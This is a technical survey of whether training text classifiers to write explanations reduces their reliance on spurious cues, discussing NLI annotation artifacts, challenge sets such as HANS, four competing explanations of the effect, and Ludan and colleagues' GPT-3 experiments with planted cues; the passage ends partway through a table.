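# Training text models to explain their answers as a defense against spurious cues

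## Spurious cues and models that explain their answers

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "offensive" or "not offensive". It learns from examples that people have labeled, and it can learn to rely on any feature that tends to appear with a label, even one irrelevant to the task. Researchers call these irrelevant features spurious cues. One proposed defense is to train the classifier to write an explanation with each label of why that label is right. Studies of this defense report results ranging from large gains to harm.

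Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, give a clear example of the problem. They picked 1,000 training posts from a social media collection so that all 500 offensive posts contained a username mention (an @ sign) and none of the 500 inoffensive ones did. They finetuned GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, on these posts to output the label. Finetuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. On test posts without this pattern, the model got 42.6% right, while the same model finetuned on an ordinary sample of posts got 79.0%. The answers of the model trained on the skewed sample followed the @ sign almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.991. For example, it labeled a harmless post offensive in which someone tags a friend and looks forward to a new film.

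The 42.6% accuracy is worse than chance. In the ordinary sample, username mentions were slightly more common among inoffensive posts, so a rule that follows the @ sign would do a little worse than guessing. Explanations did not help with this cue (38.3% accuracy, correlation 0.915), though they helped GPT-3 a good deal with several others.

### Planted cues and natural cues

A spurious cue is an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. Ordinary statistics does not make this distinction, since a classifier is supposed to use whatever predicts the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, borrow it from causal reasoning. An association is spurious if changing the feature and leaving the rest of the text alone would not change the correct label.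 For example, a username is a spurious cue for abuse because an abusive post is still abusive after the username is deleted.

A planted cue is one that experimenters create by choosing which examples enter the training set. Ludan and colleagues filtered posts without editing them. This method lets the experimenter know what the cue is, control how strongly it predicts the label, and train the same model on data without it. However, Ludan and colleagues concede that a single cue that predicts the label perfectly may not resemble the cues in real datasets.

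Natural cues are spurious cues that come from how people collected or annotated a dataset. The best-studied ones come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many workers wrote contradictions by negating something, which is an easy way to write a false sentence about a photo.

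Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than always giving the most common label, which scores around 35%, but it got 67% of SNLI right and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text. *Nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* were signs of contradiction, as were *sleeping*, which contradicts any activity, and *cat*, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some cues may come from the workers' instructions, where the sample hypothesis for entailment mentioned animals outdoors. *Animal* and *outdoors* became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

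These cues still matter to people who train models on the data. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all labeled contradiction. A small neural network reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with 89.4% from both sentences. MultiNLI contains counterexamples, but they are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples are entailments whose hypothesis has one of the four negation words.

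Natural cues are also messier than planted ones because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, every individual example can be correct. A dog is an animal, and a negation is often part of what makes a hypothesis false. The problem is the skew, which lets a model answer from the word without checking the premise. Removing these examples would also remove things the model should learn.

### Explanations and the order of output

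A free-text explanation, also called a rationale, is one or more sentences, written by a person or a model, that say why a label is right. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, distinguishes it from a highlight, which marks words already in the input, and from a structured explanation, which has to follow set rules, such as chaining facts together. Free text is useful because the reason for a label is often missing from the input. For example, if the premise describes a dog running on a race track and the hypothesis describes it running around its yard, the label is "contradiction" because people don't usually have race tracks in their yards, a reason that can't be given by highlighting words in the two sentences.

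Label-only finetuning trains a pretrained model further to output the label and nothing else. Explanation finetuning trains it to output a free-text explanation as well, either before the label or after it. Take the claim "The crack in the Liberty Bell sets it apart from other famous bells", which is true. The model reads the same claim in all three cases, and only the text it has to produce differs:

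| Format | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|
| Label-only | True |
| Explanation-first | Explanation: The Liberty Bell is famous for having a large crack in its side. Label: True |
| Label-first | True. Explanation: The Liberty Bell is famous for having a large crack in its side. |

Ludan and colleagues had the model write its explanation before the label. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) studied natural cues in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and had the model give the label first.

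For an input *x*, the model assigns a probability p(e, y | x) to each pair of explanation *e* and label *y*, where the bar means "given". The order of the explanation and label matters because the model produces text from left to right, and each order splits this probability differently.

Explanation-first: p(e, y | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Label-first: p(e, y | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

In the first line, p(e | x) is the probability of writing explanation *e* given input *x*, and p(y | x, e) is the probability of then choosing label *y* given both the input and the explanation. In the second line, p(y | x) is the probability of choosing the label given the input alone, and p(e | x, y) is the probability of then writing the explanation given both the input and the label.

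Both products are valid ways to write the joint probability, but they differ in the text available to the model when it picks the label. In the label-first order, the model produces the label before the explanation, so the written explanation cannot influence it. If training on explanations improves the label, it must do so by changing the model's weights. In the explanation-first order, the written explanation can influence the label, but it may not. The label probability p(y | x, e) is still conditioned on the input *x*, including the @ sign, so a model could write a sensible explanation and then answer from the cue. The cue can also affect the explanation itself, through p(e | x). In addition, the model trains on explanations that people wrote, but in use it has to condition on its own, including any mistakes in them.

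There is also a question of weight. The training loss adds up a penalty for every word the model should have produced, and an explanation has many more words than a label, so most of the total concerns the explanation. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, corrected for this in one of their models with a coefficient α between 0 and 1:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation)

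where *L* stands for loss. They got their best validation accuracy at α = 0.6.

### Measuring reliance on a cue

Experimenters can plant a cue in the training data, train one version of a model with the cue and another without it, and test both on the same neutral test set. The accuracy drop is the accuracy of the version trained with the cue minus that of the version trained without it. In the username example, the drop is 42.6 − 79.0 = −36.4 percentage points. A drop nearer zero means a more robust model.

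A small accuracy drop can also mean that the model had little accuracy to lose. Ludan and colleagues applied explanation finetuning to T5-base, a small model with 220 million parameters. On a true-or-false task, its accuracy averaged 41.6% with planted cues and 41.4% without them. The difference of +0.2 points looks like perfect robustness, but the model does worse than random guessing in both conditions. Accuracy drops can therefore be interpreted only alongside the accuracies themselves.

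The prediction-feature correlation is more direct. It is the correlation between a model's predicted label and the presence of the cue, and it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. Suppose a test set has 250 inputs with the cue and 250 without. The model calls 200 of the first group positive and 100 of the second. That gives four counts: *a* = 200 (cue, called positive), *b* = 50 (cue, called negative), *c* = 100 (no cue, called positive) and *d* = 150 (no cue, called negative). The correlation is

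(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The numerator is 200 × 150 − 50 × 100 = 25,000. The denominator is √(250 × 250 × 300 × 200), or about 61,237, so the correlation is about 0.41. The correlation would be 0 if the model had called the same share of both groups positive.

A correlation of zero between a model's predictions and the cue is the right target only if the cue is unrelated to the true label in the test data, which isn't always the case. One of the cues that Ludan and colleagues planted was membership in a cluster of similar texts. In their ordinary sample of social media posts, this cue already had a correlation of 0.378 with offensiveness, so the predictions of a classifier that made no mistakes would have the same correlation with the cue.

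For natural cues, researchers change the test set instead, because nobody has a version of SNLI without them. The easiest way is to pick out a hard subset, the test examples on which the cue points to the wrong label. Gururangan and colleagues called an example hard if their hypothesis-only classifier misclassified it. One of the best NLI models of the time scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Ross and colleagues instead looked for features with a statistically significant link to a label in the training data, and found 3,496 in SNLI. Their hard examples are those in which such features point to a wrong label. After they set aside examples with conflicting cues, 333 hard and 76 easy ones remained. With only 76 examples, an accuracy in the high eighties has a standard error of about four points, so small changes in the gap between easy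 and hard accuracy could be noise.

A challenge set is a new test set, built so that a model relying on a known cue gives wrong answers. The standard one for NLI is HANS, from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The cue here is word overlap. Where all the words of a MultiNLI hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment (2,158 training cases for, 261 against). HANS targets three versions of this shortcut:

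- A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. It doesn't: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- A premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. But if the doctor near the actor danced, it does not follow that the actor danced.
- A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. But "If the artist slept, the actor ran" leaves open whether the artist slept.

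McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. A shortcut gives the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models with high MultiNLI scores mostly got less than 10% of the second half right, where guessing would get 50%. BERT, the leading model at the time, scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. A model that answers "entailment" to every pair gets exactly 50% on HANS overall, so a model can score near 50% while relying completely on the shortcut.

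Kaushik and colleagues introduced counterfactually edited pairs, in which crowd workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis of a real example just enough to make another label correct. When workers edited the premise, the hypothesis kept its telltale words but the correct label changed, so relying on cues learned from hypotheses alone now led to the wrong label. BERT lost more than 30 points on these pairs. The cues may not account for the whole loss, since edited text may differ from ordinary text in other ways. In the same study, a movie-review classifier trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on the originals.

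In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write examples to fool a model. Writers saw a passage and a target label and wrote hypotheses until the current model got one wrong. Other people then checked that the label was right. After each of the first two rounds, the team trained a stronger model on the new examples and repeated the process with it. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the three rounds when trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, where chance is 33%. The scores are low partly because the test sets contain only examples that fooled some model. Unlike HANS, Adversarial NLI doesn't target a particular cue, so a low score shows that a model is fragile but not what it relied on.

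Whether explanation finetuning appears to reduce reliance on spurious cues can depend on the test. Ross and colleagues recorded how much it changed each score across all their models and training set sizes. The changes on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, had a correlation of only 0.271 with the changes on counterfactually edited pairs. A method that helps against word overlap may therefore not help against other spurious cues.

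### Where the idea came from

Training on explanations requires datasets that contain them. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowd workers explain the labels in SNLI, and called the result e-SNLI. Their argument already involved spurious cues. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations, which suggested that explanations are much harder to produce from cues. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because guessing gets a third of the labels right and practically none of the explanations, and even a model that read both sentences gave proper explanations for only 35% of its correct answers. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls e-SNLI the first significant step towards explainable NLI, but finds automatic scoring of its explanations unreliable, which is why papers check 50 to 100 of them by hand. Datasets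 for other tasks followed. For *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) collected SBIC, the source of the posts in the username example, and asked annotators to spell out the stereotype behind a post that targets a group. *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was designed to test common sense about specific people and things, such as the Liberty Bell. The sizes below for ComVE and ECQA come from Wiegreffe and Marasović, and the one for CREAK from *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025).

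| Dataset | Task | Size | What the explanation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Relation between premise and hypothesis | About 570,000 pairs | Why the label holds |
| SBIC | Is this post offensive? | 44,671 posts | The stereotype the post implies |
| ComVE | Which of two sentences makes sense? | 2,021 pairs in its pilot version, Sen-Making | Why the other one doesn't |
| ECQA | Multiple-choice common sense questions | 10,962 questions | Why the right answer is right and the others are wrong |
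| CREAK | Is this claim about a named entity true? | About 13,000 claims | Why the claim is true or false |

Early models were trained to write explanations mainly so that people could see why they answered as they did. Camburu and colleagues tried putting the label before the explanation and after it. Their label-first model was about as accurate as one without explanations (83.96% and 84.01%). Their explanation-first models, which predicted the label from the explanation alone, were about two points less accurate but wrote better explanations. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) made the method much simpler. The researchers took T5, a pretrained model that treats every task as turning one text into another, put the word "explain" in front of the input, and trained it to produce the label followed by the explanation, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The largest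 version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% on e-SNLI, and human raters accepted 90% of its explanations there, compared with 78% of the ones people had written. Its explanations also overlapped more with the reference explanations than the researchers' own attempts did. They did not take this as a sign of better explanations, because they suspected that the model had picked up spurious characteristics of the reference texts. They also warned that the model might simply make up a plausible reason after the fact.

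## Four views of what explanation training does

A model that makes up reasons after the fact could learn to write better ones without changing its answers, so any claim that explanation finetuning protects against spurious cues should include how writing an explanation affects the label. The first view is that the protection comes from the content of the explanations. The second is that it comes from simply having extra text to learn, and the third is that it comes from the extra computation that a longer output allows. The fourth view is that explanation finetuning gives no general protection. More than one view could be partly right, since gains on different cues may have different sources.

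### Content: explanations name the features that matter

Ludan and colleagues proposed the method because explanations give the model "a signal for feature relevance" without anyone needing to know the cue. We can restate this as an argument about identifiability, meaning whether the training data could separate one rule from another.

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 product reviews, and every positive review mentions a price while no negative one does. The task rule labels a review positive if the writer liked the product, and the cue rule labels it positive if it mentions a price. Both rules fit all 1,000 labels perfectly, so each label is equally probable under either rule. The labels therefore favor neither rule, and adding a million more reviews with the same skew would not change that.

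Suppose each label now comes with an explanation, such as "the writer is pleased that the battery lasts all week". Someone who labels by the task rule would write this kind of sentence more often than someone who labels by prices. If each explanation is only twice as probable under the task rule, and the explanations are independent, ten of them favor the task rule by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Even if each were only 1.1 times as probable under the task rule, 73 of them would give about the same odds, and the training set has 1,000.

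*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment similar to this example. Agents were rewarded for picking the odd one out among objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by color, the easiest feature. Agents that also learned to output explanations that always named one feature, such as shape, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

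In related tasks, explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit. Learning to reconstruct the whole image could not replace explanations either, although an image contains far more information. Both results fit the content view, but these agents learned from scratch, and their explanations were generated by a program and always named the same feature. Explanations that people write for a text dataset are much less consistent.

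Learning theory makes the argument more precise. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, studied learners that see a chain of thought, the written steps leading to an answer, as well as the answer itself. In their setup, a rule produces both the steps and the answer for any input. Consider every rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and find the one that is hardest to tell from the true rule. The "CoT information" is

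I = −log P(same steps and same answer)

where P is the probability that this wrong rule and the true one agree on a random input. A wrong rule survives *m* training examples with probability at most e^(−mI). If there are |H| candidate rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| times that. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives the number of examples that is enough:

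m = [log |H| + log(1/δ)] / I

With answers alone, the corresponding formula has ε in place of I. Since I is never smaller than ε in this setting, showing the steps can't hurt, and it can help a lot. In one simulation, the rules were small machines that moved from state to state as they read a string of ten symbols, then accepted or rejected it. The theory predicted that showing the learner the states as well as the verdict would make each example as useful as about 600 answer-only examples, and the measured factor was between 100 and 1,000. In a second simulation, with simple threshold rules, the theory predicted a factor of about 6 and the measured factor was about 5.

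Because training and test data differ when a cue is planted, Altabaa and colleagues define a slightly different version for this case. A rule counts as bad if it fails on the test data, while P measures agreement on the training data. With labels alone, the price rule agrees with the task rule on every training review, so P is 1, I is 0, and no number of examples is enough. If each example also has an explanation, and every bad rule matches the true explanations at most half the time, then I is at least log 2, or 0.69. With 1,000 candidate rules and a 5% tolerated chance of failure, *m* is (6.9 + 3.0) / 0.69, so 15 examples are enough.

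Long explanations don't necessarily make learning harder. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when a learner sees every step, the number of examples it needs does not grow with the number of steps, provided the class of candidate rules is not too rich. In both papers, though, the steps are the computation that produces the answer, which may not be true of a sentence someone wrote to justify a label.

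### Extra supervision: any added text would do

On the second view, explanations help because they give the model more text to learn, whatever their content. The extra text could act as a regularizer, keeping the model from fitting its training labels too closely. It could also draw training away from the cue. After finding that even irrelevant explanations helped somewhat, Ludan and colleagues suggested that the model might be "distracted" by them and so "forget" the cue, but they left this hypothesis for others to test.

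The most concrete version is loss dilution. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and standard finetuning averages the loss equally over all output tokens. Suppose an explanation has 29 tokens and the label has one:

L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₂₉ + ℓ(label)) / 30

With one label token and 29 explanation tokens, the label's weight in the loss is 1/30, or about 3.3%, compared with 100% in label-only finetuning. Its share of the total loss can be even smaller. A model that assigns equal probability to two labels has a label loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the explanation tokens have an average loss of 2, their losses add up to 58, and the label accounts for about 1.2% of the total.

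Engineers usually treat it as a defect when long reasoning outweighs a short answer in training. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) warns that this can happen to the safety label in models that screen text, and gives the label a separate loss term. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that handle images and text. It computes the reasoning loss and the answer loss separately, so that length doesn't matter, and lowers the weight on reasoning as training goes on.

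The defect might be useful when the data contains a planted cue. In the reviews example, only the labels reward the model for tracking prices, so reducing their weight should slow the learning of the cue. But it also slows what the model learns about the task from the labels, and a model that trains for long enough may pick up the cue anyway. Dilution is easy to test by restoring the label's weight while keeping the explanations, which should remove any gain that came from dilution.

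The same mechanism can do harm. Ludan and colleagues suspected that the extra objective made models underfit the label when they had not relied much on the cue, especially if the models were small. Ross and colleagues got better results when they trained on each example twice, once with an explanation and once without. They suspected that without the label-only copies, their models overfitted to writing explanations. If explanations were 29 tokens long and the loss weighted all tokens equally, the extra copy would nearly double the label's weight, from 1/30 to 2/31.

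### Extra computation: more tokens before the label

Current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that must answer immediately gets one pass through those layers when it produces the label. If it writes 29 tokens first, it gets 29 more passes, and it can use the results of all of them to produce the label. On this view, label-only finetuning leaves the model too little computation to apply the task rule, so it relies on a cue that takes less computation to detect.

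The cleanest test uses filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols such as dots or numbers counting up from 1. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly on common question-answering and math benchmarks. Newer models do benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition math that it had to answer without written reasoning.

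London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that adding filler tokens lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute functions that it otherwise could not. In their experiments, two-layer transformers with these pause tokens learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, but seemed unable to learn this without the tokens.

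*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains when the filler stands between the question and the answer, but none when it comes before the question. The extra-computation view therefore predicts no gain from label-first output, because the model has already chosen the label before it writes the explanation. If filler failed to help, that would be less decisive evidence against this view, because a written explanation can record an intermediate result for the model to read back, which a row of dots can't do.

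The extra-computation view also has trouble explaining why explanation training would reduce reliance on spurious cues. GPT-3 could label most of the social media posts correctly without writing anything first, but it still relied on the @ sign once the training sample was skewed. More computation makes the task rule easier to apply, but it doesn't make the model favor that rule over a cue that fits every training label.

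### No general protection: the label can still come from the cue

The fourth view starts from the finetuning loss, which falls when the model writes the expected explanation and when it gives the expected label. The loss does not require the label to depend on the explanation or on the features the explanation mentions.

This is the weak point of the identifiability argument. The 1,024-to-1 calculation compared two rules, each of which produced both the explanation and the label. A model can also combine them:

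| Source of the explanation | Source of the label | Fit to the 1,000 labels | Relative support from ten explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the review | Content of the review | Perfect | 1,024 |
| Price mention | Price mention | Perfect | 1 |
| Content of the review | Price mention | Perfect | 1,024 |

The explanations are strong evidence against the model in the second row, but they can't distinguish the model in the first row from the one in the third. On a neutral test set, the third model would write sensible explanations about batteries and still label reviews by whether they mention a price. More explanations of the same kind would not help, because the first and third models assign them the same probability.

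Altabaa and colleagues include this case in their theory. They show that the steps give no statistical advantage if the rule for the steps and the rule for the answer can vary independently. I then has the same value as with answers alone. For a perfect planted cue that value is zero, so the number of examples in the earlier calculation rises from 15 to infinity.

The explanations may also fail to favor the task rule. In an example from Ludan and colleagues, the explanation that a harmless post "does not imply anything offensive" only restates the label. A model that relies on the @ sign can produce that sentence as easily as one that reads the post. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1 instead of 2, and ten such explanations provide no more evidence than one. An explanation like "snowsuits are too thick to be worn in hot weather" is much harder to produce from a cue.

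A defender of the content view can reply that real networks don't learn the two rules independently. The same weights produce the explanation and the label, so features learned for one are available for the other. The results of Lampinen and colleagues support this reply. Their agents' explanations were a side output that never fed into the agents' actions, yet the agents usually acted on the feature they named. A pretrained language model differs because it can probably detect both the content and the cue before finetuning starts. What matters then is which of the two is easier to use for the label, and the training data don't determine that.

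Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this choice in small transformers. Each training example had an arithmetic problem of the form a × b − c, a step with the product worked out, and the answer. When all the examples are correct, a model can reach zero loss by computing the answer from either the problem or the step. The models used the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple rules, because computing the answer from the step takes one operation instead of two. In support, they found that models relied more firmly on the step when the problem was harder.

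Errors in the data could change whether a model relied on the step. With random errors in 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, a model first relied on the step and then, with more training, came to ignore it. With the two error rates exchanged, it never came to ignore the step. Wang and colleagues also conclude that shortcut features in the problem make models more likely to bypass the step. If a bias toward simplicity also determines whether text classifiers use their explanations, a classifier may well rely on an @ sign instead, since detecting one is about as simple as a rule can be. It is uncertain whether findings from a toy arithmetic model apply to a large pretrained one.

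*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also argues that training examples can teach shortcuts even when they include the reasoning steps. It identifies such examples partly by checking whether the training signal is concentrated on the answer tokens instead of the steps. Shortcuts can also make the written reasoning worse. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train a model on questions about what characters in a story believe. The dataset allowed shortcuts, and the logical consistency of the model's reasoning, as scored by another language model, fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. The trained model had no human explanations to imitate, so the result shows what can happen to unsupervised reasoning but doesn't show what explanation finetuning does.

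### What each view predicts

Experimenters can test these views against each other by changing the explanations and checking whether the gain remains. Replacing an explanation with one from a different training example keeps the extra text and computation but removes most of the relevant content. Some may remain if both examples have the same label, because the model still sees what kind of reason goes with that label. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on solutions swapped between unrelated math problems still correctly answered 82% of problems of the familiar kind.

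A scrambled explanation has the right words in random order. It still names the relevant features, so under the content view, part of the gain could remain. Filler removes the content completely. It is also a poor regularizer, because it is so predictable that the model soon has nothing left to learn from it. However, it still reduces the label's weight under an equal average.

Label-first output is the hardest case for the extra-computation view. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) found that small models gained more from explanations placed after the label than before it. However, it measured ordinary accuracy on common sense questions, not reliance on a cue.

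On the content view, if the cue is perfect, explanations should stay useful however large the training set is, because more data never exposes the cue. Natural cues have exceptions, and a larger dataset contains more of them, so the labels alone do more to teach the model not to rely on the cue. That would shrink the gain from explanations but not make them harmful. Harm fits the extra-supervision view better, because a model with plenty of labels has less need of a regularizer but is still harmed by dilution. Ross and colleagues found that explanations tended to help with little data and hurt with more.

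The view that explanation training gives no general protection is the hardest to refute, because it allows for gains on some cues and losses on others. Unlike the other views, it predicts that the same model can give good explanations and cue-driven labels. The table shows the expected effect on robustness compared with label-only finetuning. The added text comes before the label in every row except the label-first row.

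| Change | Content | Extra supervision | Extra computation | No general protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped explanations | Little or no gain | Most of the gain remains | Gain remains | No reliable gain |
| Scrambled explanations | Part of the gain remains | Most of the gain remains | Gain remains | No reliable gain |
| Filler tokens | No gain | Gain only if dilution is the cause | Some gain | No reliable gain |
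| Label-first output | Gain possible, through the weights | Gain remains | No gain | No reliable gain |
| Larger training sets | Gain lasts if the cue is perfect, shrinks if it has exceptions | Gain shrinks and may become harm | Gain remains | No steady trend; the cue may win more often |

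## Planted cues: fine-tuning GPT-3 with and without explanations

Ludan and colleagues planted cues in four classification tasks and, for each task, compared finetuning on labels alone with finetuning that also used explanations. When the training data had a planted cue, explanations made the largest GPT-3 model much more accurate on two tasks and made little difference on the other two.

### Building the training sets

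The tasks come from CREAK (claims), SBIC (social media posts), ComVE (sentence pairs) and e-SNLI, and each has two possible labels. For e-SNLI, the researchers merged "neutral" and "contradiction", so the model only has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

They planted the same four cues in each task:

- **Length:** the input has more characters than the median input.
- **Present tense:** the first verb is in the present tense.
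- **Plural noun:** the first noun is plural.
- **Embedding cluster:** the input belongs to one of two groups of similar texts. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm split the texts into the two groups. People would struggle to notice this cue by reading.

To plant the length cue in CREAK, for example, the researchers measured every claim, marked it as long or short, and sorted the claims by label. This gave four groups, and they used only two of them:

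| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Keep 500 | Discard |
| Short | Discard | Keep 500 |

In the resulting 1,000 examples, length predicts the label perfectly. The filter may also introduce unintended cues, because long claims can differ from short ones in subject or difficulty. This is especially likely with the embedding cluster, which probably reflects topic.

The researchers also drew an ordinary training set of 1,000 examples and a test set of 500 from the unfiltered data, with equal numbers of each label. Each task therefore needed ten finetuned versions of a model: two without a planted cue and two for each of the four cues. Training one version of GPT-3 cost about $5 without explanations and $7 with them.

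The explanation came before the label, but it sometimes stated the answer at the start. For the claim that Alan Greenspan was a sketch-show comedian, the explanation began with "False" and added only that the statement was outlandish. In such cases the model in effect picked the label before giving a reason.

### Results for the largest model

The table gives results for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. Each cell shows the result of label-only finetuning before the slash and of explanation finetuning after it. Accuracies are percentages, and the last three rows are averages over the four cues.

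| | CREAK | e-SNLI | SBIC | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 84.2 / 85.0 | 91.6 / 89.2 | 79.0 / 75.0 | 97.0 / 95.6 |
| Length | 60.4 / 80.2 | 69.8 / 76.2 | 50.4 / 53.4 | 91.4 / 89.4 |
| Present tense | 74.6 / 80.2 | 76.0 / 86.6 | 78.6 / 77.4 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
| Plural noun | 72.2 / 77.2 | 69.0 / 85.4 | 74.0 / 80.6 | 96.8 / 94.6 |
| Embedding cluster | 69.2 / 78.6 | 70.6 / 89.2 | 70.6 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 89.8 |
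| Average with a cue | 69.1 / 79.1 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 68.4 / 70.8 | 91.9 / 91.7 |
| Accuracy drop | −15.1 / −6.0 | −20.3 / −4.9 | −10.6 / −4.2 | −5.1 / −3.9 |
| Prediction-feature correlation | 0.540 / 0.232 | 0.494 / 0.179 | 0.372 / 0.287 | 0.140 / 0.095 |

Fine-tuning with explanations raised accuracy on CREAK and e-SNLI by 5 to 20 points with every cue. With 500 test inputs, the difference between two accuracies near 80% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so most of these gains are too large to be sampling noise. On SBIC and ComVE, most of the differences are small enough to be noise.

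The paper's text reports larger benefits from explanations than its results table does. Ludan and colleagues write that explanations reduced the average accuracy drop on CREAK by 11.3 points, but the figure in both the table and the abstract is 9.1. They also report an average accuracy gain of 6.9 points over the four tasks, based on a gain of 12.1 for CREAK. The CREAK gain in the table is 10.0, which lowers the overall average to 6.3.

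The printed averages for SBIC don't match the individual cues either, so the table above uses recalculated ones. The largest discrepancy is in the correlation after explanation finetuning, printed as 0.161 when the four cues average 0.287. The discrepancy comes from the length cue, which has a correlation of 0.670 in the main table but 0.166 in an appendix. The printed average fits the lower value, but the higher one is more believable because the three smaller GPT-3 models had correlations between 0.70 and 0.74 in the same setting. If the higher value is right, explanations lowered the average correlation on SBIC by 0.085, less than half of the reported 0.202.

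The improvement in the accuracy drop also needs care, because it has two parts:

improvement in accuracy drop = accuracy gained with a cue + accuracy lost without a cue

The 15.4-point improvement on e-SNLI combines a 13.0-point gain in accuracy with the cue and a 2.4-point loss without it. On SBIC, accuracy rose by 2.4 points with the cue and fell by 4.0 without it, so most of the apparent gain in robustness there comes from the model doing worse without the cue. Averaged over the four tasks, explanations lowered Davinci's accuracy without a planted cue by 1.75 points, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

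### Which cues the explanations removed

Finetuning with explanations gave higher accuracy than label-only finetuning in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and cue. In those 12, the label-only model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.470 with the cue, compared with 0.128 in the other four. Ludan and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when the model would otherwise rely heavily on the cue. This explains the results on ComVE, where Davinci barely used the cues and explanations could do little to reduce its reliance on them.

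However, explanations did not always help when the model relied heavily on a cue. On SBIC, the model still followed post length after explanation finetuning, and its accuracy was 53.4%. Explanation finetuning also failed against the username mentions described earlier, one of four additional cues that were each planted in a single task. It helped most on e-SNLI, where the additional cue was a word such as "woman" or "girl" in the premise. There it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6% and lowered the correlation from 0.684 to 0.080.

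The researchers suggest that usernames were so hard to unlearn because the model only has to detect a single @ sign. But a word like "woman" is also easy to detect. The explanations may account for the difference, since an e-SNLI explanation usually has to mention something in the two sentences instead of just restating the label. This would fit the view that the content of explanations matters, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

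Davinci relied little on the other two additional cues, so explanations had little reliance to reduce. In ComVE, the cue was a noun as the first word that differed between the paired sentences. In CREAK, it was wording to which an older language model assigned low probability. With label-only fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.055 for ComVE and 0.112 for CREAK. Adding explanations lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 1.5 points, respectively.

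### Cue strength and training set size

A perfect correlation between cue and label is the worst case. To test weaker correlations, Ludan and colleagues added examples to the e-SNLI training set that contradicted the embedding cluster cue. If half the inputs have the cue and the two labels are equally common, a correlation of 0.8 means that 10% of examples contradict the cue. The table shows accuracy for label-only finetuning, then for explanation finetuning.

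| Correlation of cue and label | Examples that contradict the cue | 1,000 training examples | 4,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
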